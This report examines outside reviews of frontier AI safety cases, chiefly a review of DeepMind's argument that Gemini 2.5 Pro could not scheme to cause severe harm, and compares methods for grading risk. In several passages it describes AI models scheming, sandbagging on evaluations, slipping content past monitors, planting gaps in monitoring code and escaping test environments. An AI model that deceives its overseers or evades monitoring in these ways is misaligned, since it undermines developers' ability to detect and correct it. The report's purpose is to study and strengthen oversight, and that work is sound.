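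Under this demanding definition, a company that fixed a weakness after reading an evaluation but didn't announce the fix would count as not having responded, so the figure does not mean that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. Companies might have reasons not to announce a fix, for example if describing it would help attackers get around it. But outsiders can't distinguish an unannounced fix from no fix, and a developer that wants credit for responding could usually say at least that it had made a change.

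The study also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and that only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. Casper also signed the open letter on embedded evaluators, so he already favoured stronger oversight, but others should be able to check the counts.

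The study's definition of a response also excludes corrections to a safety case. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 in answer to METR's criticisms, but that revision would not count because it changed a document and not a model or a safeguard.

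## Reviews of AI safety cases written from public documents

Most outsiders have to judge a safety case from what the developer publishes, unlike METR's staff, who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Stephen Barrett and colleagues did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), which reviews Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They also wanted to learn how outsiders should do such reviews, so they describe each step and what it yielded.

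### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It did not try to show that Gemini had good aims, which would have been much harder. It argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm even if its aims were bad. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both "top human-level" stealth and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment.
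- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough. For the first ability, DeepMind compared the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be about as good at hiding as those people to succeed.

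For the second branch, Google DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two of them. In one, the model works in customer support and can get through more requests by breaking the rules, but another system occasionally checks its work. In the other, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model must notice the limit and change the setting to finish its task.

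DeepMind itself named many defeaters, or reasons its safety case might fail. An AI might act too fast for its overseers or have far more opportunities to do harm than a person has. It might be so good at coding that nobody would understand what it had done, so it would have little need to hide its actions. A company might also oversee AI less closely than staff to save money. The tests might be too hard or too specific, DeepMind had few human scores for comparison, and the model might have done badly on purpose (sandbagging). DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future.

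### Assurance 2.0

Barrett's team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and checking safety cases. Authors must give a reason for each step from evidence to claim and justify that reason. For example, if they argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, they must also argue that the list is complete.

To counter confirmation bias, the method's founding paper, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of each one and the response to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a claim counts as unsupported until someone has settled the defeaters against it. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), someone must openly accept any remaining defeater as a residual doubt before the case is complete.

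The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This standard is demanding but qualitative, so two reviewers could follow the method perfectly and still disagree about whether it is credible that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging.

DeepMind's case does badly by this standard because DeepMind listed its defeaters without estimating how serious they were or explaining why it accepted them. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that DeepMind considered them acceptable.

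### From first reading to a list of doubts

The six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other. Their combined notes already contained many of the objections in the final review, so it is hard to know how much the following weeks of structured analysis added. The notes are an imperfect baseline, though, because the reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 just before they started reading.

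The structured analysis also left some of the early doubts undeveloped. One was that DeepMind had examined whether the model *could* scheme but not whether it tended to. A later paper, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios.

The reviewers then tried to establish what the case covered. In DeepMind's diagram, the top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm from scheming. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't specify whether the claim applied to the model alone or to the model together with its tools, memory and human overseers. The reviewers' own diagram of such a system had eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered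 only one, the model itself.

The reviewers also described their own scenarios in which a model inside Google might cause severe harm. In one, a model helping to write monitoring software leaves small gaps in it, and a more capable successor exploits them months later. In another, a safety researcher tests an agent in a badly isolated environment with internet access, and the agent gets out. The second scenario hardly depends on stealth or situational awareness, so DeepMind's tests could all be accurate and still not rule it out. A few months after the review, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, which suggests the reviewers were right to look beyond DeepMind's list.

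Two reviewers then each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named. Some of the most important are new. For instance, if someone put sensitive information in the model's instructions or gave it overly broad access, the model would not need situational awareness to get these for itself, so it might need only one of the two abilities to do harm. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

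### Grading evidence in words

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They decided not to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. A more exact calculation also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

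The reviewers instead used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. A grade describes how much the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
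| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails them | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests were good evidence because a very stealthy model should have done better on them. One required the model to do something forbidden and then hide it, and the other required it to get prohibited content past a monitor. The customer support test was less useful because a model could also fail it by planning badly. The other two had little to do with stealth. One of these measured whether a model could steer people into bad decisions, which depends at least as much on persuasion as on stealth.

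The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. DeepMind had mostly tested the model by itself, and it might be stealthier with better tools, more memory or careless overseers.

Another weakness in the evidence on situational awareness was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Counting all eleven separately would be the same mistake as treating near-copies of a prompt as independent trials.

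Splitting each claim this way shows where the disagreement lies. The reviewers mostly accepted DeepMind's results but doubted that they carried over to real use, so repeating the tests would not have helped. But the two graders found the exercise more valuable than the grades, which they called "not directly useful". Nobody had defined how much "weak" evidence should change a reader's mind.

The reviewers also found it hard to use the words consistently. They describe the last two stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. Using a number would have required them to choose between the two.

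### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's comparison with employees relies on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They offered two counter-examples:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more.
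- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

In both cases, a single change got past ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

Whether these examples refute DeepMind's claim depends on the meaning of "severe", which DeepMind's case did not define. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide where to draw the line. The reviewers needed a definition, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based this on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks.

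CrowdStrike's update counts as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half their threshold. Arguably, neither would count under DeepMind's looser description.

Both incidents were also accidents. They show that one bad change can do enormous damage, but a saboteur would have to find such a change deliberately, without being caught on an earlier attempt. The reviewers briefly mention a closer match, the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid bets that lost the bank billions of euros in 2008. This was deliberate and the loss was easily large enough, but the trader had to conceal a great deal, which fits DeepMind's view that severe harm takes stealth. The reviewers' examples therefore weaken the claim but don't refute it. Their stronger objection is that DeepMind gave so little evidence for a claim on which the whole first branch depends.

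### Counter-cases

The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first argues that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked the two abilities. A model with enough situational awareness might recognise a test of that ability and fail it on purpose, and DeepMind's case did not rule this out. The second argues that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. An AI can produce more work than people can check, and tired or rushed reviewers tend to approve what a machine suggests. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

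According to the third counter-case, testing a model is not enough, however good the tests are. The company also has to control updates to the model, protect its testing software from the model, and give someone the authority to stop a release. Other safety-critical industries already require evidence about the organisation as well as the product.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. This is a good way to find objections that a sympathetic reader would miss, but people who look for faults also tend to find them. In part of the first counter-case, they argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate through external testing alone. That objection applies to every frontier AI model, so it doesn't help much in comparing DeepMind's case with others.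 The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. A regulator who applied their standard today would probably have to refuse every frontier model. That may be the right policy, but the regulator's decisions would depend little on what was in each safety case.

### Whether the case deserved this standard

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had. DeepMind could object that the reviewers held a research paper to the wrong standard.

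The evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind cited the case in the public summary it released with the model, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "deceptive alignment" among the dangerous capabilities that the company tested. But the September 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only".

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was using the argument to reassure people about a model it had released, Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied in its report on the model that this was "very unlikely" to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth or situational awareness. The model passed 1 of 4 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests. Because DeepMind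 was now applying the argument to a released model, the strict standard seems fair, even if it was harsh on the original paper. DeepMind still set no explicit acceptance criteria for these tests, so readers can't tell what scores would have changed its mind.

The November report also partly answers the objection about sandbagging. DeepMind searched for it with automated checks and read some transcripts by hand. It found signs that the model had identified its environment as artificial, but no examples of sandbagging. These checks could still miss sandbagging that left no sign in the transcript.

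DeepMind has since changed how it treats these abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published about a week before the review, classifies them as a "tracked" capability level, which DeepMind associates with significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but DeepMind requires a safety case only at higher levels. DeepMind will accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it to "an acceptable level", or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. If DeepMind does only what the framework requires, outsiders may get a less structured argument about the next model than the one Barrett's team reviewed.

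Google DeepMind now also assesses loss-of-control risks more broadly. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate assessment of these risks, including a section on key assumptions.

### Cost and timing

One round of review took the six reviewers about one day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind had claimed that its case would also cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The review came out eleven months after the case, after Gemini 3 Pro had been released.

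Barrett and colleagues spent much of their effort reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it could cause harm. They write that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. A regulator could likewise check that a case is complete before assigning specialists to it. British nuclear inspectors already begin by listing what a good submission should contain.

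DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review includes no reply from DeepMind, so readers can't tell which of the new defeaters it accepts and which it could answer. By contrast, METR's two March reviews showed what Anthropic had changed in response to criticism.

### The chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1

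In 2026, another outside group reviewed part of Anthropic's safety evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The reviewers considered whether it could also replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a novel one. Anthropic had concluded that it could not, and the reviewers agreed, on the public evidence, that the model was unlikely to have crossed this threshold.

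This verdict sounds much more favourable than the one on DeepMind's case, but Barrett's team assessed only whether DeepMind's argument established its conclusion. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The Mythos reviewers also had serious objections to how Anthropic reached its conclusion, which relied mostly on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three of them had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. Outsiders could not check from the published account whether the experts' judgements were good.

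The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had understated the model's ability. Human participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (small pieces of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. They were not certain this affected the result, but Anthropic could find out by giving the model more resources and publishing how its score changed.

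The reviewers were most worried that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks. They wanted a third party to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

### What outsiders can settle

Public documents are often enough to check an argument's logic and its sources. Without seeing anything confidential, Barrett's team showed that DeepMind's top-level claim was broader than the argument for it. They also read the papers that DeepMind cited as evidence of expert consensus on situational awareness. The papers supported the view that situational awareness matters for safety, but did not show that "basic" awareness was the minimum a model would need to cause severe harm. Anyone can repeat these checks, and a developer can often respond by narrowing a claim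 or adding an argument.

Outsiders have much more trouble checking facts about the company. They can't learn from a published paper how carefully Google's engineers check AI-written code, or what the model can reach on Google's internal network. DeepMind's argument about oversight depends on such facts, so Barrett and colleagues could show that the argument was unsupported, but not that it was false. METR could ask Anthropic for details, which is the only reason it learned that training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

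An outsider also can't easily tell whether an analysis is missing or just unpublished. DeepMind may have had a thorough list of hazards that it kept private. If so, the reviewers' complaint is about disclosure, and DeepMind could answer it without doing new safety work. The reviewers recommend that developers say when they are withholding evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. If developers did only the first, critics would still know whether to ask for a document or for new research.

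## Whether numerical estimates bring assessors closer together

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case struggled to grade its evidence consistently in words. Numerical estimates are more exact, but they help with a disagreement only if assessors of the same system reach similar estimates or can find out why their estimates differ.

### The case for numbers

Two reviewers can both call a risk "very low" while their estimates of how likely the harm is differ by a factor of a hundred. Verbal ratings also can't be added up, so reviewers can't tell from them whether ten models that each pose a "very low" risk together pose a serious one. If each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1%.

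In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a developer predicts that AI will "significantly" increase damage from cyberattacks, almost any outcome fits. If it predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays flat, it knows it was wrong. This works best for frequent harms, because rare catastrophes don't provide enough outcomes to check a forecast against.

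The same research group, SaferAI, applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm each successful attack does. In an invented example, 100 groups that each attack ten times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. A reviewer whose total is $200 million can compare the four factors and may find that the whole difference comes from the number of attackers. Two reviewers with the same total might also find that they disagree about the factors behind it.

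Murray and colleagues hope that published numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree", but they advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. Nine cybersecurity experts who made estimates for one of the models differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and counts have no upper limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the limits of expert estimates for frontier AI remain underexplored.

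### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Chemical engineers have had several teams analyse the same plant to test whether assessors reach similar numbers. The Belgian companies Vinçotte and Solvay took part in an early exercise on an ammonia store, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

The later ASSURANCE project ran from 1998 to 2001 and also used an ammonia store as its test case. The store's largest tank held 15,000 tonnes of the toxic liquid. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the analyses of seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's Health and Safety Executive. All seven received the same documents, joined the same site visit and saw the answers to each other's questions. Six of them then estimated how often each of 11 accidents would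 happen.

The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of these accidents. The second column gives the same ratio after the organisers fixed some shared assumptions and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
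| Rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams' first estimates for the 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000, mostly because they had calculated different things. One team analysed 10 metres of pipe and others analysed 900. One assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. Once everyone used the same length and hours, the highest estimate was only six times the lowest.

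Lauridsen and colleagues write that the shared assumptions brought the teams to within one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100) on everything except the truck unloading arm, but their own figures show that the highest estimate was still more than a hundred times the lowest for four of the 11 accidents. For the truck's tank, the gap grew because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

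The unloading arm is probably the most instructive case. One team considered four ways for it to fail, including a truck moving off by accident and a worker connecting the arm badly. The team could find failure data only for the arm itself breaking, so it guessed the other three, and the guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been about 40 times the lowest. But trucks sometimes drive away while still connected, so the outlying team may have been the most thorough of the six. If the others left out a real danger, their agreement does little to show that their estimates were accurate.

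Other differences remained because the teams chose different databases of equipment failures, or different figures from the same database. Only some teams corrected for corrosion and vibration. More facts about this plant would not settle which generic failure rate best applies to it.

The teams also differed about how far the ammonia would spread. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team estimated that lethal effects would extend 570 metres, and another estimated 3,800 metres.

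The six teams that estimated frequencies agreed much more on ranking. In the first round, all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four ranked a failure of the arm that unloads ships as the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen. Its ranking was almost the reverse, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the unloading arm among the least. Counting safeguards ignores how often each one fails. AI developers who list several layers of protection without estimating how reliable each is may make the same mistake.

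The six teams also agreed on a decision, despite their different estimates. They put the number of people that an accident expected once in 100,000 years would affect at anywhere from 20 to 2,000. Every estimate exceeded the Dutch limit of 10, so they all concluded that the plant was too dangerous. Agreement was easier than usual because the organisers had invented a dense population around the plant. If the limit had been 200, the teams would have split, much as a threshold of exactly 2 divided METR and Anthropic.

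### Putting a range beside the word

Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams defined "likely event" and "catastrophic event" differently, and that several teams changed their own definitions from one project to the next. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof would break. These were professional risk analysts who had read the same documents, so less specialised readers of an AI risk report will probably differ at least as much over "very unlikely".

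Misreadings like these can do harm. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) repeats a well-known example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American decision-makers were told that the plan had a "fair chance", and people interpreted the phrase differently.

An author can prevent this by putting a numerical range beside the word. For example, the UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10% or less. That range may suit a rainfall forecast, but few people would call a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe "very unlikely". Anthropic would need ranges suited to catastrophes, and defining them would not add any support for its claims.

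Numerical estimates can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986. Engineers had expressed in words their serious worries about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small. The way a number is framed also affects how people respond to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites evidence from medicine that patients are more willing to take a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do.

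Researchers could fairly easily test whether numerical ranges help reviewers of AI safety cases. They could give half the reviewers a risk report with words alone and the other half the same report with ranges, then ask everyone what probability the developer meant. They should also ask each reviewer for their own estimate, because reviewers might agree on what the developer meant and still disagree about whether that probability was right.

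### Calculating confidence in an argument

Some engineers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. The reviewer gives each piece of evidence a score, and a formula combines the scores into one figure for the top-level claim. In principle, two reviewers who agree about the evidence then have to agree about the conclusion.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and published the work in *Safety Science* in 2017. They found that the inventors mostly supported their methods with a single worked example with a plausible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs, and got implausible results from nine of the 12 methods. They had no worked example to reproduce for two of the other three,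 and the third's example was unsuitable.

One of the nine examples is an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument works only if there are no other hazards, so the reviewer also has to say how confident they are that there are none.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
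| 85% (the inventors' example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

In the last row, the reviewer is almost certain that the engineers have missed a hazard, yet the formula still gives 86% confidence that the system is safe. Reviewers using this method would nearly always agree, because the result hardly changes with how likely they think a missed hazard is, which is one of the most important things they could disagree about.

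Graydon and Holloway found that another method's score depended heavily on how the author divided up the hazards. They imagined a system with 21 hazards and very poor evidence about one of them. The method gave a score of 0.77 for how well the evidence supported safety, which counted as acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. Nothing about the system or the evidence had changed, but the score fell to 0.08.

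Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, replied in December 2025. They agree that the hazard list result is absurd, but attribute it to the formula. Their own approach multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the rest is 90%, an 85% chance that the list is complete gives an overall confidence of 76.5%, and a 0.1% chance gives about 0.1%. They would not do the second calculation, because reviewers using Assurance 2.0 must first decide that the argument is logically sound, and nobody could accept a hazard list they thought was almost certainly incomplete.

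They consider the relabelling example contrived, because engineers who split one set of tests into ten should have less confidence in each small set than in the whole, so the total should not change much. This reply is fair when the parts are smaller pieces of the same evidence, but it is less convincing for hazards, because engineers can often describe the same danger as one hazard or as several.

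The reply makes the calculation more sensible but excludes the hardest disagreements from it, because reviewers who disagree about whether a claim is sound never reach the stage of comparing numbers. Graydon and Holloway also asked for tests of whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counter-examples with reasoning and worked examples, but do not report such a test.

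One of their formulas is useful for judging whether a precise figure means anything. It combines the risk if the safety case is right with the risk if it is wrong:

Overall risk = *P* × (risk if the case is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if the case is wrong)

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in a million, and that without the argument a reviewer would have put it at 1 in 1,000. If the reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, their overall estimate is about 1 in 20,000, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer refined its estimate to 1 in 10 million, the reviewer's estimate would barely change. The two would do better to discuss what could be wrong with the argument.

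### A panel of language models

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox, Joshua Krook and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to part of the cyber safety case that Goemans and colleagues had drafted. They had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned each copy a role, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked it for a probability. They then gave each copy a summary of all the answers and let it revise its own, stopping after five rounds or once the answers were close together.

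The team first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, but its answers were less extreme. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days.

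The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case would hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the defeaters that developers have reasons not to shut down a profitable model and that serious attacks may go undisclosed. It gave only 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to resist the training meant to bring out its abilities.

When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points. They regard this as an advantage over human experts, whose answers are harder to reproduce. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. Consistent answers may therefore give a regulator little reason to believe the estimate is accurate.

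The team next tried to combine probabilities across a small part of the argument, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depended on seven elements, including that monitoring would notice the attack within a day and that the company would follow its emergency procedure. For illustration, the team made up a probability for each element. Multiplying these gave 20% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubt about each element, gave zero confidence.

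To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Nobody can honestly claim 99.3% confidence that executives will shut down a valuable product when the procedure requires it. The full safety case has many more elements, so it would need even higher confidence in each. The calculation also penalises careful authors, because every extra assumption they spell out lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend them for general use.

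The team concluded that making the estimates could improve a safety case even though the final figure was not reliable. Someone has to ask what the monitoring consists of before giving a probability to "monitoring will notice the attack within a day". The researchers noticed that attackers often exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone finds out, which makes the claim doubtful whatever probability is assigned to it. They also worked out how much the overall figure would rise if the developer resolved a particular defeater, which could help the developer decide where to start. They think the most realistic aim for developers and regulators may be a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has tried to reduce them.

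### Bands, ranges and bounds

Reviewers who find "very low" too vague and 0.37% too exact can use bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Murray and colleagues describe a similar scheme for AI risk assessment, proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues, which combines bands for severity and likelihood into ten levels of risk. An assessor multiplies three estimates: the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse does harm.

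The ammonia project suggests that factor-of-ten bands are about as fine as assessors can justify. Even with shared assumptions, the teams' estimates often spanned one or two bands, so finer distinctions would mostly have reflected differences between the teams. However, bands can misrepresent how closely reviewers agree. Estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% would fall in different bands despite being almost the same, while 1.1% and 9% would share a band.

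A range lets each assessor show how unsure they are, but assessors tend to make their ranges too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of engineered systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Someone who had seen only one team's work would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. This is a good reason to get estimates from several teams, even when one already provides an error range.

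A bound requires less of a reviewer than a range, since the reviewer only has to say that a probability is above or below some value. If a claim needs three supporting claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the doubts add up to at most 15%, so the reviewer can be at least 85% confident that all three are true. This holds even if the three claims are not independent, which matters because reviewers of AI systems can rarely establish independence. With less confidence or more claims, the bound soon becomes too low to be useful, as it did in the cyber case.

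Bounds are most helpful when a decision depends on a single threshold. In the earlier example of the nuclear plant's extra pump, reviewers only had to agree that the yearly chance of an accident was above 1 in 20,000. The "under 1%" option that METR suggested for Anthropic's staff survey would have worked similarly.

### Whether structured arguments help people agree

Engineers often claim that a diagram or a formal structure makes a safety case easier to judge. Graydon and Holloway describe two attempts to collect evidence about such methods, but neither establishes whether the claim is true.

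Cyra and Górski gave 31 master's students short arguments, told them how strong the premises were, and asked them to rate the conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. The predictions of the researchers' formula differed from the students' ratings by about the same amount. But the researchers had set up the formula using the same students' answers, which makes this result less impressive, and nobody knows whether the students judged the arguments correctly.

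People's inconsistency in their own grading may be the more useful finding. If the same person's grades for the same claim can differ by up to a point on a five-point scale, a one-point difference between two reviewers may not reflect a real disagreement. A regulator could test for this by asking each reviewer to grade a few claims again some weeks later, before it spends time resolving a dispute over whether evidence is "weak" or "moderate".

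In the other study, Nair and colleagues showed 21 safety experts a presentation about a structured method for assessing evidence. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. People tend to respond politely to a presentation they have just watched, and the experts had no data on the method's accuracy.

Neither study compared reviewers who were given a diagram with reviewers who were given the same argument in prose, to see which group agreed more or found more flaws. The experiments Rae proposed in the debate with Leveson could make this comparison. Researchers would need to plant known flaws in the arguments, because a clear diagram could also lead reviewers to agree on the wrong answer.

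## What structured expert panels do to disagreement

Reviewers can also agree on the wrong answer because they influence each other. If a senior engineer gives her estimate first in a meeting, her colleagues may move towards it before anyone has examined her reasons. Several methods of running expert panels are meant to prevent this by controlling when people see each other's judgements.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi, one of the oldest structured panel methods, in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to every expert, and each answers privately. The facilitator then shares an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts may revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, as the panel of language models did in the cyber case.

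Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one, and for either to change their mind without embarrassment. But an expert who sees only that most answers lie between 1% and 3% may move towards the middle without learning anything about the system.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a version of Delphi that adds a discussion. Each expert first studies the questions alone and privately gives a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and they discuss the evidence and what the questions mean. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, with no need to reach consensus, and the facilitator averages these.

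The facilitator adjusts the ranges to a common level of confidence so that people can compare them. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 10, and they are 50% confident that the true value is between 6 and 14. To turn this into an 80% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/50, which gives 3.6 to 16.4. The expert can change the range if it looks wrong.

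In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would find at one reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round and were randomly split into eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second. The researchers later scored the answers to 13 of the questions against what happened.

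| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual (0 is perfect) | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of a typical group's 80% ranges that contained the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of a typical group's ranges (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

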